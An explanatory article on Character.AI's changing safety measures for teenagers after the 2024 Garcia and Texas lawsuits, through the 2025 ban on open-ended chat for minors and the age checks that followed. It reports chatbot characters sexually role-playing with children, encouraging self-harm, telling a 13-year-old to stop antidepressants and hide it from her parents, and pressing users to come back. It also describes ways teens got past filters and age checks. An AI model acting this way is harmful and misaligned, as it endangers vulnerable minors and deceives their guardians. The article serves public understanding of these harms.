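# Character.AI's safety measures for teenagers after the 2024 lawsuits

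## The company, the product and the lawsuits

Character.AI is an online chatbot service where people talk with artificial characters, such as figures from television and games, imitation celebrities, tutors, therapists and invented friends. Other users usually write these characters, and a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of it) generates their words. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in November 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. In an October 2026 court notice, a group of state attorneys general said the service had more than 20 million monthly active users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

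Many of those users were teenagers, and until the summer of 2024 the app stores rated the app suitable for ages 12 and up. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued, and over the next year the company several times changed what teenagers could do on the service.

A character is a chatbot persona on Character.AI. Open-ended chat is conversation with a character, with no fixed story, task or end. A companion chatbot is designed to sustain a personal relationship or role-play with its user.

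### How a character works

To make a character, a user fills in a short form: a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting, and a longer "definition" that usually consists of sample dialogue. The user then chooses whether the character is open to everyone, only to people with a link, or only to the user. Garcia's lawyers went through this form field by field in their complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), to show who controls the result. The creator writes only the greeting in a conversation. The model generates everything the character says after that, and creators cannot read other people's conversations with their characters.

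The definition influences the character's replies, but the model doesn't always follow it. In one of the lawyers' tests, the tester wrote a character who would never agree to tell anyone a story, then asked her for a story about Montana. She told one immediately. If characters don't reliably follow their creators' instructions, a teenager can't count on a harmless-looking character staying harmless, and any dependable limit has to come from the company, either in the model or in filters around it.

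Character.AI at first trained its own model, partly on users' conversations. On August 2, 2024, it announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the model and hired back Shazeer and De Freitas, along with several key employees. Character.AI then began adapting open models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama. Google never bought the company, and after the second lawsuit it stressed that the two were separate (Michigan Public, 2024).

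The company was short of money even then. Garcia's lawyers, relying on press reports, said the service cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 paying subscribers. At $9.99 a month each, those subscribers would have brought in roughly $1.4 million a month.

### Harmful content and dependence

People get attached to chatbots easily. In the 1960s, a simple program called ELIZA convinced many users that they were talking to a human psychotherapist, and researchers still call the tendency to attribute a mind to a machine the ELIZA effect. Character.AI's two founders knew about this tendency, having co-written Google's paper on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. The paper acknowledged that people apply social expectations to human-like programs even when they know the programs aren't human.

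Several features of Character.AI encouraged this tendency. The chat window looked like an ordinary messaging app, including the three dots that suggest someone is typing. Characters stammered and said "Uhm". Many insisted they were real people when users asked, although a line on the screen said otherwise. From March 2024, every user could hear them speak. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also pointed to the chatbots' memory of what a child had told them and their constant availability.

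Some of this is what makes fiction work. A role-playing partner who kept breaking character to say they weren't real would be a poor one. But the features that make a story absorbing can also make it hard for a 14-year-old to leave.

The families' complaints describe two kinds of harm, harmful content and dependence. Harmful content means particular messages, such as sexual talk with a child, encouragement of self-harm or violence, or a character posing as a licensed therapist. A filter can at least try to catch these because the problem is in the message itself. Dependence is harm from the attachment to the chatbot, such as lost sleep, withdrawal from friends and family, or distress when access ends. Every message might be innocent, so a perfect content filter would do nothing about dependence. It could conceivably make dependence worse, since a companion that never says anything upsetting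 is easier to stay with.

### Garcia's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024, still aged 14. (A later court order misprints the year as 2025 in one place.)

His mother alleges harm from both content and dependence. She says that characters drew him into sexual role-play and responded dangerously when he mentioned suicide. She also says he became withdrawn within a month or two, quit the school basketball team, slept too little to get to class on time, and hunted for other devices whenever his parents took his phone away. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and suspected social media.

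The timing fits Garcia's account, but it would also fit a teenager who was falling ill for other reasons and went to the app for comfort, or some mixture of the two. A complaint can't establish which explanation is right, though a trial might have.

Her lawyers, including Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center and Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, filed the case in federal court in Florida on October 22, 2024. They sued Character Technologies, both founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The two central claims, defective design and failure to warn, come from product liability law. A maker is liable for defective design if its product was unreasonably dangerous and a safer version was feasible, and for failure to warn if it didn't tell users and parents about a danger it knew of. The lawyers brought both claims under strict liability, which doesn't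 require proof that the maker was careless, and also under negligence. They added claims for deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment.

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quoted the law professor John O. McGinnis, who argued that courts can't know enough to weigh all the consequences of strict liability (liability without fault) for AI, and that it could discourage systems whose benefits are large but hard to see. Garcia's lawyers partly answered this objection by arguing that safer designs were available and would have cost little or nothing extra.

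They said which designs they meant. Across several parts of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* they listed safeguards that the service lacked or that a court should order:

- keeping the whole service for adults, or at least keeping explicit material from anyone under 18, with a compulsory subscription fee as one possible age barrier
- filters on what users type and on what the model produces, to stop self-harm content, plus retraining of any model that keeps generating it
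- clear warnings to minors and their parents, and more prominent notices that characters aren't real
- parental controls
- an easy way to report harmful conversations
- privacy settings that protect young users by default
- fewer human touches: no "I" or "me", no "um", no typing dots, no lifelike voices, no anecdotes about a life outside the app
- limits on collecting minors' data and training models on it, and deletion of models that the company had built from improperly obtained data

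The service already had some filtering. In August 2024, a tester registered as a 13-year-old received eight warnings about inappropriate content, but according to the lawyers, the sexual messages continued. So the demand was partly for effective filters.

The items about humanlike features address dependence most directly. They are also the hardest to reconcile with the product, because it is difficult to imagine a character who can't say "I". On age barriers, the lawyers noted that some other companies at least asked users to confirm that they were adults and charged a fee, but added in a footnote that they weren't calling such steps adequate.

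### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued mainly that a chatbot's output is speech, which the public has a right to receive under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Their lawyers warned that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, the Free Speech Center reported.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida signed the decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) on May 20, 2025, and it entered the record the next day. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The order therefore contains no findings about what happened to Setzer or why.

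Conway accepted part of the company's free speech argument. She agreed that it could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as earlier courts had let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output is speech at this stage. The defendants had compared characters with video-game characters and with people on social media. Conway replied that a resemblance wasn't enough and that they had to explain how a chatbot is like a protected medium. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

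FIRE, a free-speech group, calls this analysis cursory on its case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* and points out that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. Conway did spend more effort on what was missing from the defendants' argument than on building her own. She also postponed the question, so the company remained free to make the argument again with more support.

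The other main question was whether an app can be a "product", since courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects she mentioned included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a reporting tool, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

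Claims about dependence fit fairly well on the design side of that line. Claims about harmful content are harder to place, because they are complaints about words. Conway allowed them, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A family could therefore sue over a missing filter or age check, even if it couldn't sue over the message that the filter would have stopped.

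Google stayed in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged both that it supplied a component of the product, through technology and specialized computing services, and that it knowingly helped a company distribute a dangerous product, given its own staff's research into the risks of LaMDA. Evidence could still have disproved either allegation.

Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct must also target the plaintiff or happen in her presence. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request. Conway rejected for now the founders' argument that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, but allowed them to raise it again after 90 days. The other claims went forward, and the court had yet to decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death, and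 whether its output counts as speech.

### The Texas complaint and the settlement

The same two legal organizations had already filed a second case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), in Texas on December 9, 2024, for the parents of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. The boy's parents allege that characters encouraged him to harm himself, turned him against his family and his church, and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Because the girl was 11, the case also involved the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13.

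The Texas families also asked a court to take Character.AI offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects. They described the safety changes it had announced in late 2024 as illusory.

The legal blogger Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway's ruling would bring more suits. He thought such early wins might be false hope for plaintiffs, or the lawsuits might eventually destroy the AI industry. In September 2025, lawyers filed three new federal complaints against Character Technologies and Google in two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

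The parties settled, so neither of the outcomes Goldman described occurred. On January 7, 2026, they told the Florida court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle". Dawn quoted the filing and noted that the deal still needed final terms and court approval. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the deal covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and included the company, its founders and Google. The parties did not disclose the terms.

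The agreement resolved only the families' claims. Kentucky had its own complaint, and the company filed for bankruptcy that October. In the five family cases, no jury heard the evidence and no court found Character.AI or Google liable.

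## Making chat safer for teenagers

On October 23, 2024, the day after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would point users to a suicide prevention line if they mentioned suicide or self-harm. It also said it would get better at catching inappropriate content, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Within weeks it promised a separate model for under-18s with "stricter guidelines", Futurism reported. It announced that model and several other measures for teenagers on December 12, three days after the Texas families filed their complaint.

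Until the following autumn, the company was betting that teenagers could keep open-ended chat if the chat itself became safer.

### The December 2024 system

Character.AI sorted users by the birth date they entered at sign-up. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) notes that the company didn't check these dates until late 2025. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 therefore got none of the protections meant for teenagers.

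Users who gave an age under 18 talked to a separate, more restricted version of the company's language model. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company wanted to "guide the model away from certain responses or interactions" to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. The limits were strictest on romance, according to The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. This approach addresses harmful content before the model writes it. It might also reduce dependence, since romance is one way that users get attached. But a model steered away from love scenes may still write one if the character's definition and an hour of role-play push it in that direction. A teenager can also become just as dependent on a character who is only a friend.

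The next measure was classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "mentions self-harm". One set checked the teenager's messages and another checked the model's replies, and the system could block either. According to the company's guidelines, which ConductAtlas reproduces, the under-18 classifiers are "additional and more conservative" than those for adults, and teenagers can reach only a narrower set of characters. Classifiers can miss slang, and because they check one message at a time, they can also miss a scene that builds up slowly through messages that each look mild. Stricter classifiers catch more of this but also block more innocent conversation.

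A crisis-line pop-up appeared when a classifier recognized language about suicide or self-harm, but a teenager in trouble may never say anything explicit. When the pop-up did appear, the teenager still had to act on it. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, researchers who tested the service for the television program *60 Minutes* in late 2025 clicked past the message and kept chatting.

The company also stopped minors from editing a character's replies. The model had taken edited replies into account in its later answers, as TechCrunch explained in *Amid lawsuits and criticism, Character AI unveils new safety tools for teens*. A user could therefore write forbidden content into a reply and have the model continue from it. The ban closed that route to harmful content but did not address content that the model produced unprompted.

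To address dependence, Character.AI showed a notice after an hour of continuous use. The notice didn't end the session, so it could help a teenager who had lost track of time, but probably not one who knew how late it was and didn't want to stop.

Character.AI also added disclaimers that characters aren't real people, with a further warning on characters that posed as therapists or doctors. These address the risk that a teenager might follow bad advice from a fake therapist or grow attached to a fake friend. However, what a character says can weaken a disclaimer's effect.

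Most of the system dealt with harmful content. Tighter filters could also drive away subscribers, whom the company could hardly afford to lose. 404 Media reported that romantic and erotic role-play was a big draw for users of such services.

### Parental Insights

On March 25, 2025, Character.AI launched Parental Insights, a weekly email to parents about a teenager's activity. According to the company's description in THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the email gives the teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they talked to most, and how long they spent with each. It does not include what the teenager and the characters wrote. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reports that the company called this version "an initial step".

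The figures on time spent are the part that could help a parent notice dependence. Company executives had claimed that the average user spent about two hours a day on the service, and a parent might not have known that their child was using it that much.

The teenager has to switch the reports on. Harrison Dupré tested the feature with a decoy minor's account for the Futurism article *Character.AI's New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass*. The teenager enters a parent's email address in the account preferences, next to a notice that "your chat content will stay private", and the parent then has to accept by email. When the decoy teenager switched the reports off, the parent got a message. When the teenager signed out and opened a new account without the feature, the parent got no immediate message. The company's later Safety Center text, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated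 Parental Insights Tool*, requires a parent to confirm before a teenager can remove that parent, but this wouldn't stop a teenager from opening a second account.

By accepting, the parent also agreed to the company's terms and acknowledged its privacy policy, which let the company collect minors' chats and train models on them. The parent couldn't read those chats. Harrison Dupré asked whether a parent's acceptance counted as consent to this use of the chats and got no answer.

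Still, there are good reasons to keep the chats from parents. Teenagers use these services to ask about things they can't raise at home, and a transcript could embarrass them or, in some families, put them in danger. Listing the characters in a weekly report is an awkward compromise, because a character's name can reveal too little or too much. In testing for ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a character called Your Homework Helper agreed to text a 14-year-old boy at dinner time and pretend to be a school friend so that his parents wouldn't worry. Parents who saw that name in the report would think he was studying. The same testing included a character called Lesbian Hotline, a name that could out a girl to her parents if it appeared in the emailed report.

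A teenager could avoid the reports to parents by never switching them on. Making the feature voluntary protects teenagers, but those with the most to hide are the least likely to use it. Parents also couldn't set time limits, even in a later version that connected them through the company k-ID.

### Common Sense Media's assessment

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (April 10, 2025) gave Character.AI its worst verdict, "Unacceptable", and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Two doctors from a Stanford mental health lab advised the nonprofit, which reviews media and technology for families. The testers opened accounts modeled on teenagers and on adults. They then tried to provoke harms such as sexual misconduct, manipulation, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm, working from a list drawn partly from published research.

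In text chats, the filters refused many sexual prompts from the teenage accounts. Obvious signs of self-harm usually brought up the crisis line or another suitable response, but subtler signs did not. One tester described hearing voices and not eating. The character had shown concern earlier, but it responded enthusiastically to a plan to go off camping.

Voice calls were much worse. Some testers found that the teenage restrictions seemed to disappear when they switched from typing to speaking, and one character took part in violent sexual role-play with an account modeled on a 14-year-old. This looks more like a gap in the filters' coverage than a classifier misjudging a hard case. The service transcribed the calls into the chat window, so a classifier could have checked the text.

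The disclaimers also did poorly. The testers stopped noticing the one at the bottom of the chat, and only discovered while writing up their results that an arrow beside it opened a second warning. Characters often said they were AI, but on every test account characters also claimed several times to be real, to have feelings or to do human things.

The assessment has limits as evidence about the under-18 model. It collects examples but gives no failure rate, so readers can't tell how many attempts it took to get a bad reply. Some examples came from adult accounts, including a conversation with a supposed 21-year-old about mixing drugs. Common Sense Media saw some value in the service for creative writing and for teenagers who wanted to talk without being judged, but concluded that users couldn't get the benefits without the harms.

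Character.AI said its under-18 model would make sensitive content less likely, and a list of failures doesn't refute that. The voice results are harder to excuse because the company had said it was specifically targeting sexual and romantic content. Common Sense Media called Parental Insights and the company's work with outside safety experts "welcome additions", but said they didn't go far enough.

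### The ParentsTogether test

In September 2025, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published a test of Character.AI. Adult researchers created five accounts with children's birth dates and talked with 50 characters for about 50 hours in total. They logged 669 harmful replies, an average of about one every four and a half minutes.

The researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15, using accounts registered with the children's ages. The 12-year-old's account was the exception and gave the minimum age, 13. The researchers picked characters that suited each child's interests and already had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes, stating the child's age within the first five. They dropped characters that gave dull or repetitive answers and had longer conversations with the other 26. Both the researchers and the characters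 brought up sensitive subjects.

ParentsTogether Action counted each message containing harmful content as one harmful reply, regardless of its length. It sorted these replies into five categories with help from Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan. The definitions were broad, as the last column shows.

| Category | Harmful replies | Per hour | Milder conduct that also counted |
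|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 5.9 | Excessive praise, cuddling |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 3.5 | Asking for more time together |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 | 2.0 | Underreacting to a dangerous idea |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 1.2 | Unqualified mental health advice |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 0.9 | Leaving a stereotype unchallenged |

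The total therefore counts an overdone compliment the same as a simulated sex act. It also isn't the rate an ordinary teenager would encounter, because the researchers were looking for problems and spent most of their time with the liveliest characters. They didn't test adult accounts for comparison, which might have shown how much the under-18 model helped.

The worst conversations are harmful however they are categorized. A chatbot playing a *Star Wars* character advised a 13-year-old to stop taking her prescribed antidepressants and coached her on hiding this from her parents. Several adult characters started romances with children who had told them their age. The groups published the full transcripts, so readers can check the coding.

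The transcripts also show that the system blocked messages several times when a character began a sexual scene. In one case the character then urged the 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. The classifier had stopped one message, but the model went on generating a character who wanted sex with a child. Elsewhere, when the 13-year-old described harming herself, the system blocked the message and offered a helpline. She rephrased it with a common slang term, and the character replied that it sounded nice. The filters also sometimes blocked too much. When a character playing a therapist asked the girl how old she was, the system wouldn't let her type her age.

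The results on dependence are arguably more damaging, because some of the behavior came from the app's design. The researchers found no clear time limit and no point at which a conversation ended. When they took a break, many characters sent messages asking them to come back, and one account received several emails. An hourly notice is a weak measure in an app that also sends teenagers messages to draw them back after they leave. The researchers, all adults, reported feeling some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended.

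They also found that Parental Insights wasn't part of the sign-up process, so a teenager had to go looking for it.

The groups recommended limiting the service to verified adults. The company tended to respond publicly to such criticism in general terms. It declined an interview with *60 Minutes* that December and gave the program a statement that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". The Kentucky Attorney General called that statement deceptive.

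### Kentucky's chat records

Both tests relied on adults playing children. Kentucky's lawsuit offers some evidence from outside the tests in chat records from 2025. The state redacted the records when it sued in January 2026 and filed an unredacted version on October 7. Horwitz (2026) described several for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. One character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended a dangerous fast. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user complained to the company's help center that a character had turned aggressive and urged them to kill themselves.

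The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but it doesn't give every user's age, and it isn't clear how the chats came about. Those details are needed to judge the December 2024 system. If a user was an adult, the record isn't evidence about the under-18 model. If a 15-year-old entered an adult's birth date, the age check failed and the under-18 model was never used. Only a record from a declared minor's account would show that the model itself had failed. The records do suggest that the service's general protections against self-harm content still had gaps well after the company had promised to strengthen them.

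Character.AI didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted filing. When Kentucky sued in January, the company said it would "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety", according to WKMS (2026).

Character.AI could show how well its under-18 model worked much better than any outside tester could. It could have published how often users who said they were under 18 received sexual or self-harm content before and after December 2024, or how often its classifiers blocked a reply. As of April 2025, Common Sense Media hadn't found any transparency reports from Character.AI or any other companion app.

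## Ending open-ended chat and checking users' ages

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI stopped trying to make open-ended chat safe for teenagers and announced that it would remove the feature for them by November 25. The company immediately limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, Fortune (2025) reported. It would keep lowering that limit until the removal.

Character.AI said in a press release quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) that it was acting because people had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". The December 2024 system had done little about the second concern. To address it, Character.AI first limited teenagers' open-ended chat and then ended it.

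Character.AI attributed its decision to end open-ended chat for teenagers to questions other people had raised, and did not admit harm. Futurism noted that the company cited no safety research of its own. The company was also under pressure from lawsuits by several families and from a bill to ban AI companions for minors, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a day earlier. SiliconANGLE expected the app to lose about 10% of its 20 million users because of the decision.

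### What teenagers could still do

Minors lost open-ended chat but kept their accounts. They could still make videos with characters, according to MLex (2025). EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that they could also generate images, within safety limits, and reread their old conversations.

Character.AI mainly replaced open-ended chat with Stories, a structured fiction feature. A teenager sets up a scenario between characters, and the model writes what happens. This should help with dependence, because the characters mostly interact with each other, so the teenager is less likely to mistake the story for a romantic relationship.

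Replacing open-ended chat with Stories does less to control content. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Stories showed minors explicit and romantic relationships and violence. Many novels for teenagers also contain romance and violence, so the seriousness of the allegation depends largely on how explicit the stories were. But if the model was still writing explicit scenes for users who had said they were under 18, the change of format wouldn't have fixed that.

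Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI let teenagers continue open-ended conversations with ChatGPT in December 2025, under special rules for under-18s. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI tightened those rules in October 2026 to cut practical information about weapons, and promised a Community Safety Report for 2027.

A teenager who loses access to ChatGPT loses a homework tool as well as something to talk to, whereas conversation was most of Character.AI's product. But ChatGPT can also hold a long, personal conversation with a lonely 15-year-old, and a rule about weapons doesn't prevent that.

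### How the age checks worked

The new limits, like the old ones, depended on knowing who was a minor. Until then, Character.AI had relied on self-declared age. It now added age assurance, meaning methods of estimating or verifying age beyond the user's own word. For a user in the United States, the process went roughly like this:

1. The user enters a birth date. Anyone who admits to being under 18 gets the under-18 version of the service.
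2. For everyone else, an in-house model estimates age from behavior. It looks at which characters the user chooses, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, and also at the user's chats and connected accounts, according to Futurism.
3. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, the company moves them to the under-18 version right away. A user who disagrees can send a selfie to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.
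4. If Persona can't settle the question from the selfie, it asks for a government ID.

Adults don't have to do anything if the model classifies them as adults. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Character.AI says it never sees the IDs, and a company employee said they are stored for one week. ChatGPT similarly predicts age and then offers a check through Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, an ID or both, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

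The characters a user chooses are a weak clue to age, because some adults like cartoons and some 15-year-olds prefer vampires. A teenager who knows how the model works could also avoid characters that might reveal their age. Other data can help. Character.AI staff said that signing in through Google should reduce the number of adults the model wrongly flags as minors.

The model mistakenly flagged some adults as minors. PiunikaWeb reported that some adults were stuck in the under-18 version with no option to prove their age with an ID, and that the company told them to submit a support ticket.

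In November 2025, the age checks also operated only in the United States. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, told the public that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended chats from November 25, but an Australian teenager who had entered an adult's birth date faced no further check at that point.

### A worked example

To estimate how many people a system like this would misclassify, suppose that the service has 20 million users, 10% of whom are minors, and that the age classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. All of these numbers are assumed except the rough size of the user base.

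If a service has 2 million minors and 18 million adults, a classifier that detects 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults. It would miss 200,000 minors, and a third of the 2.7 million people it flagged would be adults. That share is high because the service has nine times as many adults as minors.

The table adds two variations, one with a stricter classifier and one with more minors among the users.

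| Assumptions | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% minors; catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% of adults | 200,000 | 900,000 | 33% |
| 10% minors; catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% of adults | 100,000 | 1,800,000 | 49% |
| 20% minors; catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% of adults | 400,000 | 800,000 | 18% |

In the second row, the stricter classifier halves the number of minors it misses, but another 900,000 adults have to show their face or an ID to get their chats back. Some of them will refuse or cancel their subscriptions, which gives the company a reason to prefer the looser classifier.

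The model's mistakes about adults are also easier to correct than its mistakes about minors. An adult who is wrongly flagged can appeal to Persona. But Persona only checks users the model has flagged, so its selfie check can't find the 200,000 missed minors, however accurate it is, and teenagers who want to keep chatting won't report the mistake.

The last row matters because nobody outside the company knew the real share of minors, and the company may not have known either. Fewer than 10% of users declared themselves to be under 18, according to techyes. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that bankruptcy filings later gave a similar figure for the United States, with 2.1 million of about 21 million accounts registered to minors. Both figures depend on the ages people entered at sign-up, so they leave out minors who claimed to be adults,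 the users age assurance is meant to find.

Coverage of the rollout includes complaints from individual users but no measured error rates. Character.AI could have used Persona's results to calculate how often flagged users who appealed turned out to be adults. Estimating how many minors the model missed would take more work, because the company would have to verify the ages of a random sample of unflagged users.

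Megan Garcia made a similar complaint the day after the announcement, calling the company's age verification solution "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

### False birth dates

Kentucky's complaint, filed six weeks after the ban took full effect, alleges that children could still easily get past the age checks and reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and that other workarounds were widely known. The state makes part of this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove firsthand.

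The complaint's most concrete evidence is the *60 Minutes* investigation broadcast on December 7, 2025, in which researchers logged in with a fake age after Character.AI had announced changes to make the service safer for children. The complaint doesn't specify whether they logged in before or after November 25, or how long they kept using the account.

Those details matter because a model that infers age from behavior has very little to go on when an account is new. A 14-year-old who signs up as a 20-year-old will therefore probably get open-ended chat on the first day, even if the system works as intended. A better test is how soon the system catches them. A false birth date is a minor nuisance for the company if it is caught within an afternoon, but a teenager who goes undetected for three months has plenty of time to become attached to a character. A teenager who is caught can also open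 another account.

Kentucky also called the changes voluntary and said the company could reverse them at any time. Bot Mutiny reported that the states raised age checks again during the bankruptcy, telling the court that any sale had to address them.

### What young users got from the chats

The ban took away something many teenagers valued. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied what 4,172 people wrote on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. Half of them were aged 13 to 17, about 62% were female or nonbinary, and 59% had created their own characters.

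The researchers identified three broad purposes for using characters: managing emotions ("restoration"), experimenting creatively ("exploration") and working out one's identity ("transformation"). They also sorted the characters young people made into seven types, including the Soother, the Narrator, the Trickster and the Mirror.

Stories can probably replace some of the exploration, but it's hard to see how it could replace restoration, since a teenager who wants comfort needs someone to answer. Restoration may also be where dependence is most likely to start, because a chatbot that reliably calms a 14-year-old down gives them a reason to come back every time they're upset.

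Blake and colleagues also criticize research in which adults decide in advance how children use chatbots. They suspect that some studies of harm mistake playful trolling for distress. That worry is reasonable for tests like ParentsTogether Action's, in which adults posed as children, but it does little to excuse the worst replies those adults received.

The study's sample is large but unusual, because people who join a company's official server tend to be enthusiasts, and teenagers who had quit or come to harm were less likely to be there. The study also records what users said they were doing, which doesn't show that the activity helped them.

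*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 318 posts on the Character.AI forum on Reddit by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the service for support or creative play, much like the Discord users. Some said they later lost sleep, did worse at school, drifted away from people they knew, and relapsed after trying to stop.

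This sample overrepresents people who are struggling, because those who are coping well have less reason to post about overuse. Neither study shows what share of teenagers were better or worse off with the chats, but together they suggest that the benefits and the dependence often came from the same conversations, which makes it difficult to remove the dependence and keep the benefits.

### Losing a character

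Taking the chats away could hurt any teenagers who were dependent on them. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned of the danger of withdrawing access abruptly. A teenager who has confided in one character for a year may feel they have lost a friend, and may have nobody else to confide in.

Futurism found concern, sadness and anger in the comments of users who said they were minors. Some blamed parents or the developers, and others blamed fellow teenagers. One wrote that if those teenagers had "just interacted with AI normally", none of this would have happened. These comments aren't evidence of lasting harm, though the most isolated teenagers may not have commented.

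The falling daily limit eased the change somewhat by giving teenagers almost four weeks to get used to losing open-ended chat. Blake and colleagues report that the company had recently put average use at about 75 minutes a day, so the initial two-hour limit would have affected only fairly heavy users, who presumably most needed the time to adjust.

But the gradual approach helped only minors the company had already identified. Under the rules staff described, a user whom the model flags moves to the under-18 version immediately. A 16-year-old who had lied about their age and was flagged in January would have gone from unlimited chat to none in a single day. Being able to reread old conversations might soften this or make it harder to move on.

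This is a reason to give each newly identified minor some warning, a few weeks of shrinking chat limits and directions to a person who can offer support. It is not a strong argument for letting teenagers who depend on open-ended chat keep using it.

Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said teenagers had already left for other platforms that were "not as safe", according to techyes. This is plausible, because companion chatbots are easy to find and many have weaker filters. If most of the banned teenagers moved to one of those, the ban could have made things worse for them.

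The claim is also convenient for the company and hard to check. If Anand was judging by declared ages, some of the teenagers who seemed to leave may have opened new accounts claiming to be adults. Every service could use the same reasoning to avoid being the first to set a limit.

### Was an age limit the right fix?

Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. He called the decision "a step in the right direction", but insisted that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. His praise deserves some weight because he is suing the company, but he gave it on the day of the announcement, before anyone could see how well the ban worked.

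Meetali Jain, who was also working on the families' cases, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company should have had an age limit from the start. Her larger objection was that it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since adults are susceptible to manipulation too. She expected the next wave of lawsuits to focus on adults.

She seems to be right about incentives. The age limit changed who could use open-ended chat, not how the chat worked. The company had now largely adopted the safeguard that Garcia's lawyers had requested in 2024 to keep minors out. It hadn't adopted the ones they had requested to make characters seem less human, which would also have protected adults and any teenagers the age checks missed.

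Adults can reasonably choose things that are bad for children. An adult who enjoys a character with a lifelike voice and a good memory might resent losing both because a 14-year-old could get hurt. This is a fair defense of age limits in general, but it depends heavily on accurate age checks. The case for changing the product for everyone gets stronger as the checks miss more minors.

Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, saw the decision as self-regulation, like film and video-game ratings. She said the First Amendment encourages companies to make such choices about whom they talk to. Kentucky would presumably reply that the company could reverse a voluntary decision.

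### The AI Safety Lab and the changes of 2026

On October 29, Character.AI also promised to set up and fund the AI Safety Lab, an independent nonprofit working on safety for AI entertainment, according to MLex. The lab might usefully have measured how often the age model was wrong, or followed teenagers after they lost their chats to see how they were doing and where they went. But depending on one company for money made the lab vulnerable, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy within a year.

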